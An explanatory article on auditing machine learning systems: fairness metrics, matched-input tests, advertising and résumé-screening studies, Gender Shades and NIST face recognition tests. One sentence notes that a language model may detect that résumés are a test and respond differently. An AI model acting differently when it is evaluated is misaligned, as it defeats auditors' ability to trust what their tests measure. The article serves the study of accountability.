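# Auditing machine learning systems: documentation, testing and accountability, and what carries over to generative AI

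## What it means to audit a machine learning system

An audit of a machine learning system is an independent check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations. Its purpose is to hold someone accountable for what the auditor finds. Machine learning systems are programs that derive their rules from examples, such as past job applications or labelled photographs, instead of having a programmer write them. Companies and public bodies use them to rank job applicants, place advertisements, match faces, set priorities in hospitals and welfare offices, and advise judges. The rules are hard to read, even for the people who built the system, and the owners usually keep them private. Researchers, journalists, companies and public bodies began to audit these systems from about 2013. They now face the same task with generative models, which produce open-ended text, images,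 code or actions instead of a score or a label.

### The parts of an audit

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, found that the word "audit" had come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including ordinary accuracy tests. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, defined an audit more narrowly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability.

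In practice, an audit has five parts: a target, an expectation, evidence, a judgement and a consequence. Suppose the target is a product that screens résumés. The expectation might be that it recommends women and men at similar rates, and the evidence could be a year of its recommendations. The auditor then judges whether any gap is large enough to matter. The consequence may be that the vendor repairs the product, the employer drops it, or a regulator opens a case. Some auditors work from a published list of AI principles and others from a numerical limit. The vaguer the expectation, the more the audit depends on the auditor's own judgement.

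Birhane and colleagues' definition excludes abstract studies of fairness and tests of toy models that researchers trained for the purpose, since nobody deploys those models or is accountable for them. It includes tests of a substitute when the product itself is inaccessible, such as the open-source vision library used by Proctorio, a program that monitors students during exams. A team inside the same company can count as independent if it is separate enough from the engineers. Consequences are the part of the definition most often missing. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators and others, and found that recalls, redesigns, bans and policy changes seldom followed.

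A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. A model's score can serve as evidence in an audit, but someone still has to say what score would be good enough for a particular use and who must act if the model falls short. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, makes a similar distinction. It uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a system or company and "verification" for confirming a specific claim. An auditor may do both to give other people grounds for relying on the result.

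An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system might harm and how, usually made by the organisation that plans to build or use it. An auditor can check whether the organisation made an assessment and, later, whether its forecast was accurate.

### From a score to a decision

Much of the older auditing work concerns classifiers, models that sort cases into classes. To build one for hiring, a developer gives a program past applications and their outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit those outcomes well. The model then scores a new application by converting it into numbers and combining them using the weights. Someone must choose a threshold score, and the tool advances every applicant at or above it.

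The ten applicants below are invented. The threshold is 60.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Able to do the job | Tool's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 91 | Yes | Advance |
| 2 | A | 84 | Yes | Advance |
| 3 | A | 76 | No | Advance |
| 4 | A | 63 | Yes | Advance |
| 5 | A | 42 | No | Reject |
| 6 | B | 88 | Yes | Advance |
| 7 | B | 71 | Yes | Advance |
| 8 | B | 65 | No | Advance |
| 9 | B | 55 | Yes | Reject |
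| 10 | B | 38 | No | Reject |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances. It is 80% for group A and 60% for group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so group B's ratio counts as one.

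Three further measures require the ability column. The false positive rate is the share of unable applicants whom the tool advances, which is one in two for both groups. The false negative rate is the share of able applicants whom it rejects, which is none of three in group A and one of three in group B. Precision is the share of advanced applicants who are able, which is three in four for group A and two in three for group B.

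If the threshold rises to 70 and the model stays the same, group B's impact ratio drops to 0.67, but the gap in false negative rates disappears because the tool now rejects one in three able applicants in both groups. An auditor who expects equal false negative rates would fault the tool at 60 and pass it at 70, while an auditor who applies the four-fifths rule would fault it both times. At a threshold of 50, both would pass it. The auditor therefore has to state the expectation before anyone can say whether the tool meets it. Ten applicants are also far too few for a real finding, since one more success in group B at the original threshold would lift the ratio from 0.75 to 1. Real employers also rarely have the full ability column, because they never see how the people they turned away would have performed.

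Confidence thresholds have caused disputes. Vecchione and colleagues recount how the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, ran Amazon's face recognition product on photos of members of Congress and got 28 false matches to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had used a threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The group replied that 80% was the product's default setting. The default is the better test of how the product behaves when customers use it, since many of them will never change the setting.

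The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Its official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to finish rescinding the Guidelines in November 2026. Congress has not changed the statute, and employers may still be liable for disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a policy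 that looks neutral, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) pointed out. Auditors can still easily calculate the impact ratio, but they can no longer assume that a federal agency will treat a result of 0.75 as a warning.

### Who audits, and what they get to see

A first-party auditor works for the developer, a second-party auditor is a contractor the developer hires, and a third-party auditor is an outsider with no contract with the developer. Other writers classify auditors differently, which causes confusion. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract "internal", including hired firms. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for independent firms even when the developer hires and pays them.

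Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, warn that internal auditors may collude with the people they audit, and that managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. Audit firms hired by the company need to stay on good terms with their client. Outside auditors are free of both pressures but struggle to get information, and Birhane and colleagues add that companies may retaliate against outside auditors or attack their methods.

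Auditors can have several kinds of access to a system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough to show that two near-identical applicants receive different scores, but seldom why. Records of past decisions show what happened to real people. Documents and interviews with staff can establish what the company knew, which tests it ran before launch and who approved the result. With white-box access, the auditor can use the code and weights to trace how the model arrives at an output. An auditor may have one kind of access without another. For example, a regulator might hold every record of a welfare system's decisions and never see its code. Mökander and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly to mean access to the whole organisation, including its staff and facilities, so readers need to check what the term means wherever it appears. Brundage and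 colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading developers' models could only send queries. How much access is enough remains in dispute.

### Where the practice came from

One ancestor of the machine learning audit is the field experiment on discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups and researchers worked together to measure how often landlords, employers and others discriminated, when they had little law to invoke and had to rely on persuasion. In the 1970s the US housing department paid for large studies in which matched Black and white testers looked for the same homes. Later researchers used written applications instead of testers. In the best-known case, which Vecchione and colleagues describe, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with made-up résumés that differed in the race the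 names suggested. The white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks. Courts have accepted such tests as legal despite the deception, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023). The other ancestor is the financial audit, in which a professional reviews a company's confidential books against a common standard and publishes an opinion. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

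### What changes with a generative model

The rates in the table can be calculated only when a system makes decisions that can be counted. A generative model often doesn't. It may write a letter, answer a medical question or edit a program, and someone must first decide what counts as a bad answer. When the output is a choice, such as when a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank ten résumés, the auditor can calculate selection rates again. But the model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different ranking each time, and small changes in wording can also affect the result. The auditor therefore has to repeat each request and report how much the results vary.

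A system with many uses is harder to audit. A résumé screener has one job, and an auditor can look up the rules for it. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) argue that a generative model's possible outputs are nearly limitless, so nobody can guard against every risk in advance and no set of standards could cover most of the harms. They therefore distinguish compliance audits, which check a system against fixed rules, from risk audits, which look more openly for what could go wrong, and they recommend both for a general-purpose model.

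Developers keep updating the model and the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Most assessments still examine a system at only one point in time. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change.

A model may also pass through several companies before it affects anyone. For example, one company might train the model, a second might build a recruiting product on it and add its own instructions, and an employer might configure the product and act on its advice. If the product favours one group, the cause could be the training data, the added instructions or the employer's settings. An auditor who examines only one company may miss the cause, and each company can blame the others.

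### Auditing the developer, the model and the application

In 2023, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues proposed dividing audits of language models into three layers, and the 2024 paper extended the scheme to generative AI in general.

The top layer is a governance audit of the developer. Auditors review how the company manages risk, map who is responsible for what, and assemble a trail of documents on how it built the model, which would include model cards (short summaries of a model's uses and limits). This layer requires the deepest access, covering staff and internal documents as well as training data.

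A model audit comes next, after initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a product. The model's eventual uses are still unknown, so auditors test traits that should matter in many of them. The 2023 paper suggests four: performance across tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to attempts to extract private training data, and truthfulness. For truthfulness it cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but notes that a model with a high score might still be unreliable in a specialist field. Auditors at this layer need direct access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal workings.

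The third layer is an application audit of each product. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and within the uses the developer intended, then measure its effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. Ordinary query access is often enough, though auditors sometimes need the input data as well.

Findings from each layer are meant to inform the others. In the recruiting example, the model auditor might report that the model handles non-native English badly. The application auditor would then check whether the recruiting firm had allowed for that. Logs of the product's failures would go back to the developer, and a governance auditor would check that the developer had some way of using them.

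The scheme is a design based on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, not on a trial. It has several acknowledged limits. Traits such as robustness and truthfulness are hard to measure, and companies may learn to game whichever metrics auditors adopt. The scheme does not settle who should do the auditing, and the institutions to support it did not yet exist when it was proposed. The 2024 paper adds that any fixed procedure will go out of date as systems become more autonomous. Some harms, such as the loss of translators' jobs, cannot be addressed by audits and require political responses. Governance audits also assume that there are few developers, which could change if models are cheap or freely available.

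A further difficulty is that the scheme would make governance and model audits obligatory but application audits selective. Yet the paper itself says that unjust discrimination depends so much on context that auditors can judge it properly only in the application. Application audits also most resemble the older audits of hiring and welfare software, and they are the only ones that an outsider with only query access could carry out.

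## Testing a system from outside with matched inputs

An outsider who can only send queries to a system can still test it for discrimination by sending inputs that match in every respect but one. Résumé experiments on employers used this method, and researchers have since applied it to search engines, advertising systems and language models.

### From a pair of inputs to a finding

To test whether a résumé screener treats women and men alike, for example, an auditor writes down the suspected behaviour and the measure that would reveal it before seeing any output. The auditor then collects a varied set of résumés, copies each one, and changes the first name and any other signs of gender on the copy, such as "he" in a reference. Both versions go to the screener with the same job description, and the auditor compares the share of each version that it advances.

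A gap may have causes other than gender. It could be chance, which the auditor can reduce by testing more résumés. The vendor may have updated the product between two batches, so the auditor should submit both versions of a résumé at about the same time. A website may respond to the auditor's browsing history or location, so the auditor clears the history and keeps the location fixed. Names are harder to control, because a first name can suggest age, class and nationality as well as gender. Using many names for each group helps. So does a control pair of two names from the same group, which shows how much the output varies when the group stays the same.

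*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 published audits and found four ingredients in the successful ones: a system that affects the public, a specific suspected behaviour, a convincing baseline and a clear measure. In a matched pair, each version is the baseline for the other, but other tests need a baseline from elsewhere. To test whether Google's image search showed too few women in various occupations, researchers compared the pictures with US labour statistics. An auditor can't change the colour of a person's skin and keep the face the same, so the Gender Shades study of face analysis compared products on one balanced set of photographs. Bandy also warned that auditors can almost always find some measure that suggests a problem and companies can usually find one that suggests none, which is a good reason to choose the measure before testing.

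### Five ways to collect the evidence

The older housing and hiring experiments estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords or employers, none of whom mattered much individually. An algorithm audit usually targets one large company, which can fight back. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five audit designs that take this into account.

In a code audit, the auditor reads the program. US regulators made something like this possible in 1984, after American Airlines had arranged the results in its reservation system, SABRE, to favour its own flights. A new rule required the operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked how they ordered flights and how they weighted each criterion. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would work for modern platforms, because the platforms' code is too complicated to interpret by reading it and may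 behave harmfully only when it runs on particular data.

In a second design, the noninvasive user audit, the auditor asks ordinary users what they saw or has them share their searches and results. This doesn't disturb the platform, but users' memories are unreliable and the auditor controls nothing, so the cause of any difference stays unclear. In a scraping audit, a program sends many queries and saves the answers. One journalist found 76,897 film categories on Netflix this way. Scraping suits public information, but it reveals little about how a platform treats different people because the program doesn't behave like a user.

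Auditors can use sock puppets, which are programs posing as users. The auditor chooses each one's traits, including traits that real people may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) built browsing profiles that imitated people of different races and genders. According to Bandy, the profiles imitating white users received more housing advertisements, while those imitating African Americans received more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes.

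The last design, the crowdsourced audit, replaces the programs with paid or volunteer testers. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising, mainly because US law seemed less likely to punish testing done by people than the same testing done by a program. But people are better at collecting outputs than at spotting faults in them. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), 21 recruits examined a search engine built for the study. They raised concerns that standard accuracy measures leave out, but they also came to trust the more capable of the engine's two ranking models and missed results that the researchers had manipulated.

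Scraping was the most common method in Bandy's review, used in 30 studies. Sixteen studies recruited users, 12 used sock puppets and four examined code, with some combining methods. Thirty studies audited Google and eight audited Facebook. Most audits looked for discrimination or for distortion of news and information, and some of the results favoured the companies. For example, audits of Google, Facebook and Apple News found little sign that personalised search and news feeds trap people in "echo chambers" of agreeable opinion, which many scholars had feared. Bandy called for more replication because companies update their systems often enough to make findings out of date.

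### Two advertising cases

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a Google search for "Latanya Sweeney" brought up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records but had no arrest on file under that name. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether searches for other names brought up similar ads. Sweeney started with 63 first names, most from earlier studies of names given mainly to Black or white babies, and used them to collect 2,184 full names of real people online. Available photographs matched the expected race for 88% of the Black-identifying names and 96% of the white-identifying ones. Sweeney then searched for every full name on google.com and reuters.com, clearing the browser's stored data each time.

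On reuters.com, 60% of the Instant Checkmate advertisements for Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", against 48% for white-identifying names. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. On google.com, 92% of the company's advertisements for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, against 80% for white-identifying names. The gap was wider in how often the company's advertisements appeared at all, which these percentages don't show. Google.com displayed 366 of them for 835 Black-identifying names and 66 for 1,349 white-identifying names.

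The inputs were not perfectly matched, because the names belonged to different people with different surnames. A few first names went against the pattern, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew "arrest" 81% of the time on reuters.com. The cause also remained unknown. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* reports that Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, whatever the first name, and that both companies denied racial profiling. Google's system may have favoured whichever wording had drawn more clicks for similar names, which would have reproduced the prejudices of the people searching.

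Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, got further in establishing cause by buying advertisements themselves. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. It runs an auction for each free slot, based on both the advertiser's bid and its own estimate of how relevant the advertisement is to the user. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements to find out what this second stage does.

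Advertisements for eleven kinds of job ran over the same 24 hours with the same budget and target audience. Those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Some housing advertisements reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was 51% Black.

Facebook does not report race, so the team used voter records from North Carolina, which list it. They uploaded records of only white voters from some regions and only Black voters from others, then inferred race from the region in Facebook's delivery reports. For housing, they ran each advertisement a second time with the two groups' regions swapped, in case tastes in property differed between regions.

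The design also dealt with the other obvious explanations:

- **Time of day.** All the advertisements in a comparison ran at once.
- **Budget.** Money did matter. One identical advertisement reached over 55% men on the lowest budgets and under 45% on the highest, so the team kept budgets equal in later tests.
- **Competition.** Rival advertisers may bid more for some users than for others, but all the job advertisements faced the same rivals for the same people.
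- **Viewers' reactions.** The team made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Across the United States the "masculine" squares still went to an audience that was 58% male, and the "feminine" ones to an audience that was 44% male. Facebook's software must have classified the pictures itself, since viewers had nothing to react to.

Outside tests usually do not show causes, a weakness that Bekavac and Mayer (2026) also criticise. The transparent pictures partly overcame it by showing that the skew came from Facebook's automated estimate of relevance, but they did not show what that estimate had learned or what the company's staff knew about it. Reading the code would not necessarily settle those questions either. Bekavac and Mayer traced the recommendation code that the social network X had published and found 13 places where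 the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out.

The Facebook study covers only the advertisements that the team ran, so it does not measure how skewed job advertising is in general. It showed that an employer can choose a neutral audience and still reach mostly men. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a system to reduce such gaps in delivery.

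### How many inputs a test needs

Sweeney also looked separately at names from a people-search site. The word "arrest" appeared in 57% of 271 advertisements for Black-identifying names and 51% of 256 for white-identifying names. A gap of that size would appear about one time in seven even if race made no difference, so this smaller sample is inconclusive on its own.

An auditor can work out the necessary size in advance. Suppose a screener advances about half of all applicants, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups. Two further choices are needed. The significance level, here 5%, is how often the test would raise a false alarm if there were no gap. The power, here 80%, is how often it would detect a gap that really exists. The number of inputs per group is then approximately

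n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the base rate of 0.5, d is the gap of 0.05, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. The result is about 1,570 inputs in each group. Halving the gap to 2.5 points quadruples the requirement to about 6,280. With only 100 inputs per group, the measured gap would have to reach about 14 points before it counted as significant.

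This formula assumes that the two groups contain unrelated inputs. Pairs made from the same résumé need fewer inputs, because differences between résumés cancel out. If the two versions of a résumé get the same decision 90% of the time, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the same 5-point gap. Such pairs are an advantage of testing software, because an employer who received one résumé under two names would notice, while a language model given each version in a new session would have no access to the other.

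Submitting the same résumé to a language model repeatedly usually gives an auditor less information than submitting new ones. An auditor who submits 50 résumés per group 40 times each collects 2,000 answers per group, more than 1,570, but any quirk in a résumé affects all 40 of its answers. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ measures how closely answers to the same prompt agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for complete agreement. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 98 independent ones. If the model always gives the same answer to a given résumé, they are equivalent to 50. Repeats show how consistent the model is about a given résumé, but to learn how it treats applicants in general, the auditor needs more résumés, names and job descriptions.

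### Résumés given to language models

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan treated hiring as a search problem. They put different names on more than 500 résumés and used three language models to score how closely each résumé matched a job description. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

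Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found a different pattern. They took applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district, altered them to suggest a particular race and gender, and asked chat models to rate the candidates. The models slightly favoured women and candidates who were not white. The researchers suspected that this came from the later stage of training in which developers try to correct a model's biases. The two studies used different kinds of model, documents and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but neither finding can safely be generalized to all language models.

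The instructions around the résumé also affect the result. In earlier experiments with short, artificial prompts, telling the model not to discriminate had seemed enough to remove any gap between groups. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12% then appeared despite the warnings against discrimination, with no sign of bias in the models' written reasoning. In every model that showed gaps, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

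Requiring the model to be selective may explain part of this. If a model recommends nearly everyone, the gap between groups can only be small, even if the model is biased. A low threshold had the same effect in the invented example of a screener with ten applicants.

How the question is asked can also change the result. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. All of them chose the women more often. When the models rated each CV alone, the difference almost vanished. Most models also tended to prefer whichever candidate came first, so an auditor who always listed the men first would have got a misleading result.

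An auditor who tests a model with a made-up prompt therefore learns little about an employer who uses that model with other instructions. It is better to test the employer's actual product, with its own prompt, its usual job descriptions and the cut-off the employer applies in practice. Even then, the result holds only for the version tested, and all three companies have released newer models since 2025. A model may also detect that the résumés are a test and respond differently.

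A matched test also can't replace the comparison of selection rates that New York City requires for hiring tools. A test that varies only the names would miss a screener that ignores names but penalises career breaks, which more women than men have taken. Conversely, a tool could have equal selection rates overall and still mark down individuals because of their names.

### Simulated teenagers on TikTok

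Sock puppets remain useful for testing platforms that adjust to each user. The EU's Digital Services Act bans large platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested how well this ban protects teenagers on TikTok. In December 2025 they created pairs of accounts in Germany, with one account in each pair posing as a minor aged 16 or 17 and the other as an adult aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. The team dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because the videos were too hard to classify.

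For one day the programs searched for their topic and then watched, liked and saved matching videos. They then used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days, and TikTok showed them 7,095 videos. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, sorted the videos into advertisements bought from TikTok, promotions labelled by their creators, unlabelled promotions, and everything else. Its classifications matched those of human checkers about 90% of the time.

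The team measured profiling by taking the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The difference for minors was between 84 and 93 percentage points for labelled and unlabelled promotions combined, compared with only 10 to 16 points for advertisements that TikTok was paid to show to adults, whom it may legally profile. The law defines advertisements as promotions that the platform is paid to show, so most of the promotions the simulated teenagers saw fell outside the ban.

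This finding is strong, but it isn't evidence that TikTok singles out minors, because the adult accounts also received closely matched promotions, with differences of 60 to 87 points. All the accounts had been used for days to signal interests to the system. The evidence that TikTok follows the rule for advertisements it sells is much weaker. The three minors' accounts received only 28 of these in total, and three of the seven shown to the gaming account were about gaming, significantly more than expected on the team's own test. The study also used only one account for each combination of age and interest. The hundreds of advertisements in one account's feed all depend on the same history, so, like repeated answers to one prompt, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

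### The tester's legal position

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that automated accounts may break a platform's terms of service, but argue that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act permits their use in research on systemic risks. The article requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. It does not mention fake accounts, so the argument may not cover every sock-puppet study. The European Commission has begun to enforce this access requirement. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

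In the United States the main worry was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. When Sandvig and colleagues described their five designs in 2014, one of the researchers had recently received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under this law. Christian Sandvig, Karrie Karahalios and two other researchers later sued the government because they wanted to test job sites with fake profiles. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The planned research was therefore legal, so the judge dismissed the case.

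The ruling does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether limits written into a contract can count under it. Companies can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers, even though using real people had seemed the safest approach in 2014.

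Outside testers of generative models depend on the developer for their accounts, and their searches for dangerous outputs can look like misuse. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing from software security, where companies often invite outsiders to report faults. Researchers would follow agreed rules and report flaws in a standard format. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of problems and commit not to punish people who test in good faith (a "safe harbour"). A shared system would pass each report to every company affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

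A safe harbour of this kind would help most when testers deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards. It matters less for a résumé audit run through a paid account, which can usually stay within the terms of service. The company being tested would still decide what the safe harbour covers and could exclude embarrassing subjects. The protection also would not bind prosecutors or other companies.

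## Comparing products on a shared test set

A matched test shows how one system responds when an auditor changes a single detail of the input. An auditor can compare several companies' products by giving them all the same inputs, with known correct answers, and counting each product's mistakes. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades* with software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

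### Gender Shades

Existing test sets had too few dark-skinned women to measure how well such software worked for them. In IJB-A, a US government collection of photographs of 500 public figures, only 22 were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the African and Nordic populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The portraits were freely available on government websites.

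The researchers labelled skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. Three people labelled every face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The labellers judged gender from names, titles and appearance. They used only "male" and "female", the two answers the products could give.

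In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three companies sold this software to other developers, so the researchers could test it as ordinary customers. The table shows the share of each group whose gender each product got wrong.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
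|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A company that published only the last column could have advertised an accuracy of 88% to 94%. Overall accuracy is an average across the four groups, weighted by their size, so it depends on each group's share of the test set. In IJB-A, 59% of the people were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's product had kept the same error rate for each group on IJB-A as it had on this test, its overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%. Looking at gender and skin type separately also understates the problem. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

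The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the gap by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and consistent. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors on them means little, but the product also classified all of the roughly 190 darker-skinned men correctly. Neither image quality nor skin colour can therefore be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the products' training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender, but they could not check this from outside the companies.

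Official portraits are also easy to classify, since people face the camera in good light. Errors would probably be more common in everyday photographs.

### What happened after the companies were told

The auditors followed a procedure similar to one in computer security, where researchers give a company time to repair a flaw before announcing it. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper, with company names removed, and told them when it would become public. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018.

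*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making the products worse for other people.

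IBM had reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%, on its own copy of the test. It had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union had a similar dispute over confidence thresholds.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies not included in the first study. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. These error rates are similar to those of the named companies before the audit.

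There is some evidence that public naming led to the improvements. Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the largest improvements were for the group that the study had highlighted. But the comparison had no control group. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the publicity had reached it too.

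Even if the audit caused the repairs, publicly naming the companies was only one part of the audit. IBM released its new version two weeks after the newspaper report, so it had probably started work when it received the private warning. The companies may have responded more to the prospect of publicity than to the publicity itself, and each may have worried about falling behind the other two. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test many companies, publish the names of a random half, and test them all again.

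### The official version: NIST's face recognition tests

Software that guesses gender sorts one photograph into a class. Face recognition software compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score, and treats them as showing the same person if the score reaches a threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, pointed out that many people had cited Gender Shades as evidence about face recognition, which it had not tested. The three worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that collects algorithms from developers and runs them on photographs from other agencies.

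For the 2019 report, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs, including police mugshots and pictures from visa and immigration applications and border crossings. It counted false positives, in which the software matches two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two pictures of the same person. NIST used the same threshold for every group because real systems normally do. Many academic studies had adjusted the threshold until the groups had equal false positive rates, which hid the largest differences.

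False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had higher false positive rates than men. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, although NIST did not investigate causes.

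The harm from a false positive depends on how the software is used. It can let a stranger unlock a phone, or make an innocent person a suspect in a police search. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. The way officers used the software contributed to these errors, and a test of the algorithm alone can't measure that.

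NIST still runs these tests. Its *FRTE Demographics* compares one-to-one algorithms, which check whether two photographs match, across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. A hundredfold difference between groups may therefore involve very small rates. But comparing one face with 350,000 others in a search, at a rate of 3 in 100,000, would produce about ten false matches, so search systems need stricter thresholds.

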